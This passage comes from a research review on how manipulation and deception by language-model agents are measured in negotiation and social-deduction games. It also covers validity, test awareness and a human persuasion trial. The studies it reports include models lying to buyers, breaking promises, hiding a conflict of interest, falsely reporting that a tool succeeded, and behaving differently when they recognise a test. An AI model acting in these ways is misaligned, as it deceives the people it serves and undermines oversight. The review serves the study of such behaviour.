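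Checking promises against orders would show one broken promise out of three, whichever way the fleet goes, but it would show the same for a player who made three sincere promises and then changed its mind about one. Incompatible promises are stronger evidence of duplicity, especially if the player makes them in the same round of messages. If they are several rounds apart, Russia may have changed its mind in between and failed to tell Turkey.

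But Russia may only be trying to stay friends with both neighbours. It can also set them against each other with promises it keeps. Suppose Austria has an army in Serbia and Turkey has one in Bulgaria. Russia promises Austria that its fleet in the Black Sea will support an attack on Bulgaria, and promises Turkey that its army in Rumania will support an attack on Serbia. Both attack and Russia keeps both promises, but the attacks are two against two, so neither army moves. Researchers should therefore keep a separate count of cases where a player promises two others help against each other, whether or not it could keep both promises.

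Both counts are constructions, and no study described here reports either of them.

### Reports about an absent player

Another measure concerns what a player tells one ally about another. Suppose Austria privately tells Italy that it wants peace with Germany, will leave Tyrolia empty, and is worried about the German army in Munich. Italy tells Germany about the worry and falsely adds that Austria has asked for help in taking Munich.

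One of Italy's two reports about Austria is false, a rate of 50%. Italy has also shared the only alarming fact and neither of the reassuring ones. Using the slant score from the previous section, with alarming facts in place of favourable ones, Italy scores 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum.

Claims about what someone said are easier to check than claims about what they intend. Researchers can use a full log to check whether Austria asked for help against Munich. The log could also help settle the spring 1901 dispute in the first section, where France and England each told the other what Germany had been saying. If Italy had said only that Austria would attack Munich, researchers would have to compare that prediction with Austria's later orders, and Austria might have changed its plans because of Germany's reaction.

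Li and colleagues counted how often Diplomacy players share information about a third player, so part of this measure has already been used. Their labels don't record whether the information was true, and the rates of false and one-sided reports are new proposals.

### Two players' ratings of each other

Neither count shows whether relations between the targets worsened. To measure that, researchers could replay one moment of a game with and without the third party's message and compare how the two targets rate each other. The table gives invented results for 120 replays of each version, using the scale from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally). Germany, the third party, sends its message only to France.

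| Outcome | Without Germany's message | With Germany's message |
|---|---|---|
| France's average rating of England | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| England's average rating of France | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Replays in which either attacks the other | 18 (15%) | 36 (30%) |

The message halves the sum of the two ratings, from 1.8 to 0.9. England never saw the message, but its rating falls too, perhaps because France became less friendly. The attack rate rises by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 25. To complete the test, researchers would have to check that Germany also ended up better off, for example with a value function like Cicero's.

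This measure is also a construction. Duffy and colleagues combined ratings with replay, but they measured how Turkey's messages changed other players' opinions of Turkey. The Werewolf study *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* is closer because it measures how much one player's accusation changes a model's suspicion of another player.

### Committee games with a chosen victim

The committee games of Abdelnabi and colleagues contain the most explicit instruction to divide a group. The researchers prompt the adversarial party, who wants no deal, to isolate one of the others. They name the victim in one version and let the adversary choose in the other. A deal can pass with one party opposed, and the adversary always opposes it, so pushing one more party below its threshold is enough to block the deal.

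The researchers also tested greedy parties, who want a deal but care mainly about their own score. They ran each set-up 20 times with GPT-4. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two other models. The table shows how often the final deal satisfied enough parties to pass.

| Set-up | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini (repeat) | Qwen2.5-72B (repeat) |
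|---|---|---|---|
| All parties willing to compromise | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| One greedy party | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two greedy parties | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| Adversary picks its victim | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Adversary has a named victim | 58% | 70% | 85% |

With GPT-4, agreement fell from 81% to 58% when the adversary had a named victim. But with 20 games per set-up, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −5 to 51 points, so it could be due to chance. The drop did not recur when the experiment was repeated. Qwen2.5-72B reached agreement equally often with and without an adversary, and GPT-4o mini did so more often with one. The clearest result in the original experiment is the damage from a greedy proposer, who has a veto and writes the final deal.

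The original rates may also be somewhat too high. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the scoring program lowered the proposer's threshold by ten points in every game, and that it used an earlier deal when it couldn't read the final one.

The victim's score is better evidence than the agreement rate. In both studies, the victim scored lower when the adversary was told to target it than when the adversary could choose its target. The adversary's point values were the same in both versions, so its preferences can't explain the difference. The comparison may understate the effect of targeting, because in one game that Abdelnabi and colleagues show, an adversary free to choose picked the same party that the other version named as the victim.

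But a low score may mean only that the other parties liked the adversary's terms, not that they trusted the victim less. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that the attack worked best when the adversary's preferences matched those of the proposer and the funder, which gave it a strong coalition from the start. Some parties also noted privately that the adversary's proposals differed from everyone else's, and those willing to compromise often followed the majority instead.

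The point tables would allow a more direct measure, though it is only a proposal. Researchers could count how often each of the other parties proposes a deal that meets the victim's threshold, then replay the talks without the adversary's messages and compare. If the others make fewer acceptable offers when the adversary speaks, the adversary has reduced their cooperation with the victim.

### Private deals in *Cooperate to Compete*

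An agent can tell each partner a different story in private channels, unlike in public committee talks. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game built around such channels. Four players fight over 12 territories under rules loosely based on the board game Risk. Each has a secret objective, to control two regions at opposite corners of the map, and the first to achieve it wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages, and no rule enforces the resulting deals.

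The researchers ran over 1,100 games with more than 16,000 private conversations. One game is a good example of the tactic. Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later turned on Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used its help for several more turns, and then betrayed it to win. But Blue might have attacked Green anyway, since they were rivals for the same victory, and the researchers did not replay the game without Yellow's message to check.

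In 82 games, one person played against three AI agents. People kept 65.4% of their agreements, compared with 70.2% for a mixed group of six models, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). They were clearly less reliable only than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%. These results only partly support O'Neill and colleagues' description of people as "significantly less reliable partners" than the models. People also seemed to bargain harder. They made 56.3% of their deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the mixed group, a borderline difference (p = 0.057).

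To measure how far players attack the same opponents they negotiate with, O'Neill and colleagues use a score called negotiation–attack separation. For each opponent, it takes the smaller and the larger of two numbers, the attacks on that opponent and the conversations opened with it:

Separation = 1 − (sum of the smaller numbers ÷ sum of the larger numbers)

Suppose Red opens four conversations with Blue and attacks it once, and attacks Green three times without talking to it. Red's separation is 1 − (1 + 0)/(4 + 3) = 0.86. A lower score means more overlap between the players Red talks to and the players it attacks, which can be a sign of betrayal. But the score ignores the order of events, so making peace after a war counts the same as attacking a friend.

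The researchers then gave agents from the mixed group different instructions and ran 162 games with each set of instructions. GPT-5.2, which had access to the agents' private reasoning, judged whether an agent had deceived its partner in a conversation.

| Added instruction | Games won | Conversations with deception | Agreements kept | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% | 0.93 |
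| Stay with one partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% | 0.96 |
| Demand better terms | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% | 0.90 |
| Ask for military support | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% | 0.89 |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% | 0.87 |

Agents that could not negotiate won only 12.3% of their games, so talking clearly matters more here than it seemed to for Cicero. It is less clear that deception matters. The instruction to deceive raised the win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, but asking for military support raised it to 30.9% with hardly any extra deception. The gap between those two results is three games out of 162.

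Agents that stayed with one partner deceived it much less often. Perhaps much of the deception in the other games came from having to manage several partners with conflicting interests. But the instruction also told agents to return to their partner every turn whatever happened, which alone may have made them more honest.

None of these scores measures what an agent did to the relationship between two others. Most of the data for such a measure exist, because GPT-5.2 also extracted the terms of each deal, including who would attack whom and when. Software could search these records for a player who agreed with Blue to attack Green and with Green to attack Blue. It would have to search a full round of turns, since a player can open only one conversation per turn but may also receive offers from others.

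### Does knowing whom to trust help?

An agent that tries to divide a group should have less success if the others recognise it. Sarker and colleagues tested this in TASMAN, where the same five parties play 20 games and one secretly wants no agreement. After each game, every party updates a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. The researchers compared scores set by a formula based on counts of good and bad behaviour, by a fixed list of criteria, and by the model's own judgement.

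The honest parties soon identified the adversary. By the fifth game in the main setting, they trusted it less than every other party in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and the method. Random scores would produce this result about 25% of the time.

But this knowledge didn't reliably lead to agreement. In the main setting, Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement in 41.5% of games without trust scores and 46.5% with scores based on its own judgement, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate rose to 53.5% when the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes. In a second setting with fewer hard bargainers, the same guidance helped more, raising the rate from 45.5% without trust scores to 68.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was usually better at identifying the adversary when it used its own judgement, but gained nothing in the main setting.

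Sarker and colleagues also gave Grok the trust scores it had formed without guidance and changed only the instructions. In the second setting, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, so the scores contained useful information that the model hadn't been using.

A breakdown in cooperation is poor evidence that the adversary has divided the honest parties. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores, an honest party had proposed a deal that was good enough for every honest party, but one hard bargainer voted it down together with the adversary. That hard bargainer usually knew who the adversary was. It was holding out for better terms and rarely noticed that its vote would decide the outcome.

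A fall in trust can mislead in the same way. With the fixed criteria, when Gemini voted on a proposal from a party it distrusted, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer and was the adversary only 27% to 30% of the time. Several of the criteria penalise parties for rejecting deals, which hard bargainers do often. The adversary may have benefited from this distrust without doing anything to cause it.

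Researchers could use TASMAN to measure how much an adversary gains from distrust between honest parties. They would lower only the honest parties' trust in one another and compare agreement rates. Sarker and colleagues ran a related test with random trust scores, which didn't reliably raise or lower agreement, but those scores also changed how much the parties trusted the adversary.

### Betrayal and suspicion in elimination games

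In elimination games, players vote one another out, so the record shows who turned against whom. *The Traitors* (2025) describes one such game for language models. The traitors know one another, talk in a private channel, and remove one faithful player each night. During the day, everyone debates and votes to remove a suspect.

Faithful players share the same goal throughout, so a change in their interests can't explain why they turn on each other. But they don't know who the traitors are, so they will make some mistakes even if no one misleads them. We can construct a score that accounts for this by comparing how often faithful players vote against one another with how often they would by chance. Suppose there are three traitors and seven faithful players. A faithful player who votes at random will choose another faithful player six times out of nine, or 67% of the time. If faithful players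 cast 80% of their votes against one another, the excess over chance is 13 percentage points. Comparing this with games in which the traitors say nothing would show how much of the excess comes from their messages.

A Werewolf game in *MultiAgentBench* (2025) shows how much harm players can do to their own side. The Seer, who can discover other players' roles, identified a werewolf on the first night. The Witch had an antidote that could have saved the Seer but distrusted its teammates too much to use it. The case study attributes the villagers' defeat to this distrust and poor cooperation. In a benchmark that counted werewolf wins, this game might be taken as evidence that the werewolves had turned the villagers against one another.

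Other studies of group games measure betrayal by broken promises. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decide how many tokens to contribute to a group. Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, about ten times the rate of any other model. Grok also contributed very little, but was openly uncooperative and almost never deceptive. These figures distinguish a dishonest partner from a selfish one, but a broken promise to the whole group doesn't set its members against each other.

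The village game in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* adds private messages and lets agents inspect each other. In one published six-agent game, the manipulator's contributions differed from its promises by an average of 7.5 tokens per round, and nobody caught it. In the first round, two agents inspected agent 6, and only agent 6 inspected the manipulator. The scores don't show whether the manipulator had directed suspicion at agent 6. Researchers could test this by comparing how often agents inspect an innocent player after a private accusation with how often they do so when the accusation is removed.

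### Alliances that break by themselves

The main difficulty for all these measures is that alliances in competitive games end even when no one tries to break them. Only one player can win *Cooperate to Compete*, and two players who need different regions today may need the same territory five turns later. Even without special instructions, agents in the game failed to keep about 30% of their agreements. If Yellow writes to Blue and Blue then breaks an agreement with Green, Yellow's message may not have been the cause.

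Comparing alliances that received messages meant to divide them with alliances that didn't would not show whether the messages work. A skilled player targets alliances that are already under strain, because they take less effort to break. The targeted alliances would therefore fail more often even if the messages had no effect.

Replay avoids this bias because the alliance is under the same strain with and without the message. In the invented results for Germany's message, France or England attacked the other in 15% of replays without the message, so only the rise above 15% measures the message's effect.

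Researchers would still have to check the message's content. If Yellow truthfully warns Blue that Green is about to attack, the warning may end Blue and Green's alliance. But Yellow has manipulated Blue only if Yellow left out something that would have changed Blue's mind, such as having urged Green to attack.

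## Does a manipulation score in one setting carry over to another?

Each score described so far comes from one game with its own rules, but people who quote these scores usually want to know whether a model is manipulative in general. Whether the scores can show this depends on their construct validity, which is the extent to which they measure the trait they are named after.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two main expectations with an example from mathematics. Two tests of mathematical skill should largely agree on which models are good at it (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity). By the same standard, a model that often breaks promises in Diplomacy should also often mislead others in a committee game, and neither score should merely track general ability. The correlation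 between Diplomacy scores and Chatbot Arena ratings raises doubts about discriminant validity.

Safety benchmarks often don't meet these expectations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, and some, including several on ethics and bias, agreed more with tests of general capability than with one another. Whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge predicted their agreement better than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. Two manipulation scores could therefore agree just because similar judges produced them. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, since "manipulation" may cover several separate tendencies.

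### One set of models in six environments

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) looked for this kind of agreement in manipulation scores. They ran 13,590 scenarios with six models: Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two that they label GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. (The technical names in their appendix point to GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, so the last two labels may be wrong.)

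| Environment | What the tested model does | Score | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Splits 100 tokens with a copy of itself, in proportion to the valuations they state | Share of valuations overstated by more than 10% | 5,400 |
| Debate | Argues the false side of a claim before three jurors | Shift in the jurors' beliefs | 4,140 |
| Village | Decides how much to give to a pool shared by six agents | Share of its tokens that it keeps | 540 |
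| Sales | Answers a buyer's questions about a product | Share of answers that are misleading or false | 1,350 |
| Committee | Rates four candidates and has a secret tie to one of them | Gap between its ratings of that candidate and of the others | 1,080 |
| Inbox | Sorts a manager's email under pressure to play down one topic | How much more often it buries messages on that topic than other messages | 1,080 |

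The researchers varied framing, incentive and difficulty in every environment. Framing had five levels, from a prompt that forbids manipulation to one that permits it. Incentive had three, from no reward to a high one. Difficulty, meaning how far the circumstances work against the manipulator, also had three. In Sales, for example, the product was good, mixed or seriously defective.

The buyer in Sales follows a script and asks the same five questions whatever the seller answers. Software then checks each answer against a record of the facts. In one published example, Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a permissive prompt, sells a used car that is listed at 90,000 km but has done 150,000. It repeats the false figure to the buyer and describes two collisions as "very minor cosmetic bumps". When the buyer asks about known issues, it says that belts wear out with age but not that the timing belt is due for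 replacement. The software marks the timing belt answer as accurate and gives the conversation a score of three misleading or false answers out of five. A human check of 30 answers agreed with the software on all of them, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 10%.

Committee adapts the hidden profile described earlier. Five agents, four of them neutral, rate the candidates on four criteria, discuss them for two rounds and rate them again. In the published example, Claude Opus 4.7 has a tie to a blogger, the weakest of four possible conference speakers. It gives the blogger 62 points out of 80, more than any other candidate, while three of the neutral agents give 18, 29 and 34. It then argues that the blogger's online following would bring in registrations, without mentioning its own interest. But the score uses only the first, private ratings, which the model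 submits before the discussion, so it measures favouritism and would be the same if the model had stayed silent.

### An average correlation of 0.055

Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models in each of the first five environments and compared each pair of rankings using Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. The average correlation over the ten pairs was 0.055. The correlation between Debate and Sales was −0.54, and the most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales. The researchers conclude that models don't seem to have a stable tendency to manipulate.

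Six models are too few to establish this. If two rankings of six models are unrelated, their correlation has a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45, so it would have to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant. None of the ten pairs comes close. Averaging the ten correlations adds less precision than it seems to, because all ten pairs involve the same six models. A standard calculation for agreement among five rankings gives a rough 95% interval of −0.14 to 0.59 for the average correlation, so the results are consistent with anything from no common tendency to a fairly strong one.

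Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that correlations from a small sample of models can mislead. Two agent-safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 over seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 over 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Two tests of compliance with harmful requests did agree, with a correlation of 0.72 over 19 models after an adjustment for general knowledge, so scores can agree when tests measure nearly the same behaviour.

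Zaman and colleagues' five scores measure different things. Debate counts changes in the jurors' beliefs, so it measures how well manipulation works. Sales counts what the model says to a buyer who can't be persuaded of anything. A model that lies often but unconvincingly should therefore rank high in Sales and low in Debate, even if neither score has any measurement error.

Some of the scores also count behaviour that deceives nobody. In a published Bargaining game between two copies of Claude Opus 4.7, one copy values the tokens at 1 and the other at 80. The first openly offers to state a number above its true value so that they can split the tokens equally. The second suggests that both state 80, and they do. The software records a lie by the first copy, although its partner proposed the number and knew it was too high. In Village, an agent that announces it will contribute nothing gets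 the highest possible score.

Finally, the rankings use only results from the permissive prompts, which differ in strength. The Bargaining prompt says the model "may use strategic misrepresentation", whereas the prompt in the published Village game instructs it to promise high contributions and give less. The average of 0.055 is therefore based on how far models go when they are allowed or told to manipulate. It doesn't show whether their behaviour is consistent when nobody mentions manipulation.

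### Misstated acts and misstated facts

Zaman and colleagues' other main finding is about what makes a model manipulate more. They distinguish tasks in which the model misstates facts from tasks in which it misstates what it will do or acts manipulatively, drawing on a classification of deception in *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026). The table shows how strongly the scores responded to each factor, averaged over the six models. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

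| Environment | Type | Framing | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Acts | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| Village | Acts | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Inbox | Acts | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Debate | Facts | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| Sales | Facts | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.087 |
| Committee | Facts | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 |

Difficulty matters most in the three tasks about facts, and framing or incentive matters most in the other three. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) also found that deception increased with task complexity in most models.

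The pattern appears in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and environment, but six models in the same environment aren't six independent tests. When Zaman and colleagues treat each environment as a cluster, the p-value is 0.106. With only six environments, it could hardly have been much lower. There are 20 ways to label three of them "facts" and three "acts", so random labels would separate the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time.

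The labels are also open to dispute, because an agent that overstates its valuation in Bargaining seems to be misstating a fact about itself. If Bargaining moved to the other group, the split would no longer be clean.

Difficulty may also affect some scores for reasons unrelated to manipulation. In the difficult Committee slates, the favoured candidate is worse than the others, so an honest rater's scores would change too. In the easy debates, the jurors already doubt the true claim, so their belief in it can't fall much.

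The researchers used Inbox to test the split. Before running it, they predicted that framing would matter at least twice as much as difficulty, that incentive would have little effect, and that framing would matter most. All three predictions held, which is better evidence than a pattern found after the fact. But the first was fairly safe, because difficulty in Inbox meant only that two, five or eight of the 20 messages concerned the sensitive topic, which doesn't obviously make any one of them harder to bury. Framing mattered only slightly more than incentive, and the p-value of 0.106 already includes Inbox. Nobody has yet run an equivalent test with a new task about facts.

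The large differences within single models are stronger evidence that a score doesn't always carry over, because they don't depend on a correlation over six models. With a permissive prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its favoured Committee candidate 20 out of 20 on every criterion and comparable candidates 0, but only 19% of its Sales answers were misleading or false. Claude Opus 4.7 buried almost no messages in Inbox even with permission, yet it was in the middle of the group in Debate, Sales and Committee.

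### Ordinary conditions and pressure

A benchmark that uses the same measure in every task gives a cleaner comparison. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them from 2026, on tool use, coding and long office tasks, none of which are negotiations. In a typical deception, the model reports a successful download after the tool's output showed that the file doesn't exist. Each of the 1,532 tasks has a neutral version and one that adds pressure, a reward, weak oversight or conflicting goals. A single model, Claude Fable 5, judged all the results and agreed with the combined verdict of human reviewers in 97% of 100 sampled cases.

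The paper doesn't report correlations between the tasks, but its deception rates allow a calculation.

| Tasks compared | Neutral version | With inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use and coding | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Tool use and long tasks | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Coding and long tasks | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Under neutral conditions, models that deceived more in one task tended to do so in the others. With an inducement, this correlation almost disappeared, much as in Zaman and colleagues' permissive scenarios. A model's behavior without pressure may therefore carry over better than its response to pressure. The evidence is weak, since each correlation has a standard error of about 0.35 and some of the nine models are closely related. With an inducement, most models also deceived in over 80% of the long tasks, which makes them hard to rank.

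Results from neutral tasks can't replace a test under pressure. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of the neutral long tasks and in almost 100% of those with an inducement. General ability doesn't account for the differences, since more capable models given an inducement tended to deceive less in tool use but slightly more in coding.

### If the game allows lying

A more basic objection, discussed in the first section, is that a model that lies where the rules allow it may only be playing the game. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to earlier game-based tests. They use the term "magic circle" for a space with its own rules where normal social obligations don't apply.

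Researchers can test this by changing what the prompt permits, as Zaman and colleagues did with framing. When the prompt demanded honesty, lies in Bargaining fell below 5%. In Village, Grok 4 kept none of its tokens under a prohibitive prompt and 96% under the permissive one. The objection is partly right, since much of this behaviour depends on permission. But the same comparison shows which models continue the behaviour without permission. In Inbox, Llama 3.3 still had a suppression rate of about 20% after being explicitly told never to let the topic affect how it handled a message.

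Most real situations neither permit nor forbid manipulation so explicitly. The prompt with no such instruction is the closest match in the experiment, so a ranking based on it would be better evidence of the propensity to manipulate than the ranking based on the prompt that permits manipulation.

### Ten stories with the same rules

LieCraft keeps a game's rules the same and changes the story around them. Five players go on three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to cooperate or defect, and the defectors learn what everyone else chose. The players then pass around a hand of cards, and each secretly plays one that helps or harms the mission. A bad hand can force a cooperator to play a harmful card, so a harmful card doesn't prove that anyone defected. Even five cooperators who play perfectly have about a 9% chance of playing three harmful cards in a mission. After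 each round the players talk and vote on whether to stop, and at the end the cooperators can accuse a suspect by majority vote.

Defectors score extra points if they sabotage the mission without being caught. Olson and colleagues set the points so that players should score somewhat higher on average by defecting than by cooperating.

The ten stories include a fantasy quest, a hospital that allocates care and a police force whose officers can abuse their authority. In a reversed crime story, the cooperators are the criminals. Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models from 2025 or earlier. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated.

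| Model | Fantasy | Hospital | Policing | Insurance | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 97% | 86% | 99% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 79% | 87% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 36% | 12% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 29% | 22% | 23% | 20% |

Qwen2.5 behaved as the objection predicts, usually defecting in the fantasy story and usually cooperating in the hospital one. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected in every story, so the fantasy setting can't explain its defection. Gemma3-27B contradicts the objection, because it cooperated in the fantasy story and defected as a police officer. Leaving out the reversed crime story, ten of the 12 models cooperated less in the fantasy story than on average in the eight realistic ones.

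The published rates also show how well models' ranks in one story predict their ranks in another. The rank correlation averages about 0.57 between pairs of realistic stories, but only about 0.20 between the fantasy story and each realistic one. With 12 models, a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so the gap suggests but does not establish that a test involving a hospital or an insurance office would be a better guide to other serious settings than a fantasy game.

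Another experiment suggests that role choices reflect more than the conventions of games. Olson and colleagues altered some open models to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. If models treated defection as just another legal move, removing this tendency shouldn't change how often they defect. But the alteration may have affected other behaviour too, and the altered models were worse at achieving their goals.

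A model's tendency to defect is different from its skill at deception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely defected but won nearly half the time when it did. Models that were better at spotting defectors were also more successful as defectors, which suggests that the success rate partly measures general skill at the game. When GPT-4o classified the successful deceptive messages, outright falsehoods made up no more than 9% of any model's messages. Most models relied mainly on steering the discussion, which a count of lies would miss.

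The prompts still explain the rules and scoring after the story changes, so a model may detect that the hospital is only a setting for a game.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that notices an artificial setting may conclude that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research in which leading models, when asked, can tell test transcripts from real use well above chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that this ability grows with model size, and that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model under evaluation seemed to recognise the test.

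The effect of test awareness on behaviour is less clear. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but this may be because the same models are more careful in general. In experiments that changed a model's internal awareness of a test, the size and direction of the change in safety-related behaviour varied by model. One study changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. Another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

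Prompts that push openly for deception may reveal a test's purpose. When Xu, Yu and colleagues increased the number of inducements from one to four, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and its explicit refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The researchers suggest that the added inducements made the deceptive intent more obvious. The model may have recognised a test, or just a request that it should refuse.

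Zaman and colleagues didn't measure whether their models recognised the environments as tests. If a model recognised Committee as a test but not Sales, its rank could change between them even if its underlying tendency to manipulate were the same. Researchers could ask the models afterwards which transcripts looked like tests and compare the rankings in environments that seemed equally realistic. This would correct for the problem only roughly, because a model that identifies a test when asked may not have noticed it while playing.

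## Do the measures predict manipulation of people, or conduct outside games?

A manipulation score has criterion validity if it predicts an outcome that matters outside the test, just as a driving test does if people who do well on it later have fewer accidents. Researchers could check game scores against three kinds of outcome: changes in what people believe or do in controlled trials, the results of real negotiations, and incidents involving agents that companies have deployed.

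Testing whether the measures predict manipulation of people, or conduct outside games, requires results for the same models in both the games and those other settings. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a multi-party game, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from trials of how AI influences people and from reports of what agents do in tasks other than negotiation games.

### Nine studies with 10,101 people

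Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest trial specifically on manipulation. It consisted of nine studies, all testing Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether police should use live facial recognition. About a third of them then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as moving them towards a riskier investment fund. The steered version's prompt included instructions to use particular manipulative cues. The unsteered version's prompt contained only the goal and an instruction not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

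Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In some of these decisions, they could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake a bonus on their investment strategy, or give up a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. Participants learned at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were invented.

The table shows the percentage of participants in each category, calculated from the paper's counts. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or already leaning the model's way and moved at least half of the remaining distance. "Flipped" covers people who switched from the other side to the model's side.

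| Subject and outcome | Cards | Unsteered chat | Steered chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
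| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had the largest effect in finance, where the odds of staking the bonus were 1.52 times as high after a steered chat as after the cards (95% interval 1.28 to 1.81). The difference in policy donations could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.25, interval 0.99 to 1.58), and in health the chats had no clear effect on what people did. Beliefs generally changed more than actions did.

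The cards were also one-sided, so these differences show what a chat adds to biased reading material, not the full effect of biased advice. The health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were persuasive by themselves. This may partly explain why the model did so poorly in health, though participants also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there than in the other subjects.

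Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers conclude that findings from one country may not hold in another. But these comparisons pool the people who read cards with those who chatted, so they show that people in India responded differently in the experiment, for instance by committing money more often in the policy and health tasks, but not that the model influenced them differently.

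### More manipulative messages, similar results

In the policy studies, a language model checked every reply from Gemini for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies in steered chats and 8.8% in unsteered ones. Yet nearly the same share of people changed sides, 49% in steered chats and 46% in unsteered ones. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 10 percentage points, so the more than threefold increase in manipulative replies had at most a moderate effect on how many people changed sides.

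The other subjects complicate this result. In health, steering raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, and in finance it raised the share whose view grew stronger from 42% to 49%. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy chats, so it isn't clear whether cues explain these gains. The prompts also differed in more than steering, since only the unsteered one told the model not to deceive. The evidence supports the researchers' claim that the frequency of cues doesn't *consistently* predict success, but it doesn't show that manipulative cues are useless.

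Results also varied by cue. People were less likely to change their minds in chats with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in chats where the model maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting. The cue counts are also unreliable in difficult cases. The judge was correct on about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set, and such errors could hide a real link between cues and success.

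This matters because many game measures count cues of some kind. The rate of broken promises, the share of conversations with deception and the share of deceptive messages all describe what the speaker does. If the policy result carries over, a model that breaks half its promises in Diplomacy may be no better at changing people's minds than one that breaks a tenth of them. Those counts might still predict how often a model would *try* to manipulate people, but measures of influence would be a better starting point for predicting how often it would succeed.

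### The objection to games, and a reply

Akbulut and colleagues object to benchmarks that rely on games or simulated attacks because they leave out the open-ended, high-stakes situations where real harm occurs. They also argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person actually changes their view, so the accuracy of a test with simulated people depends on how closely they respond like real ones.

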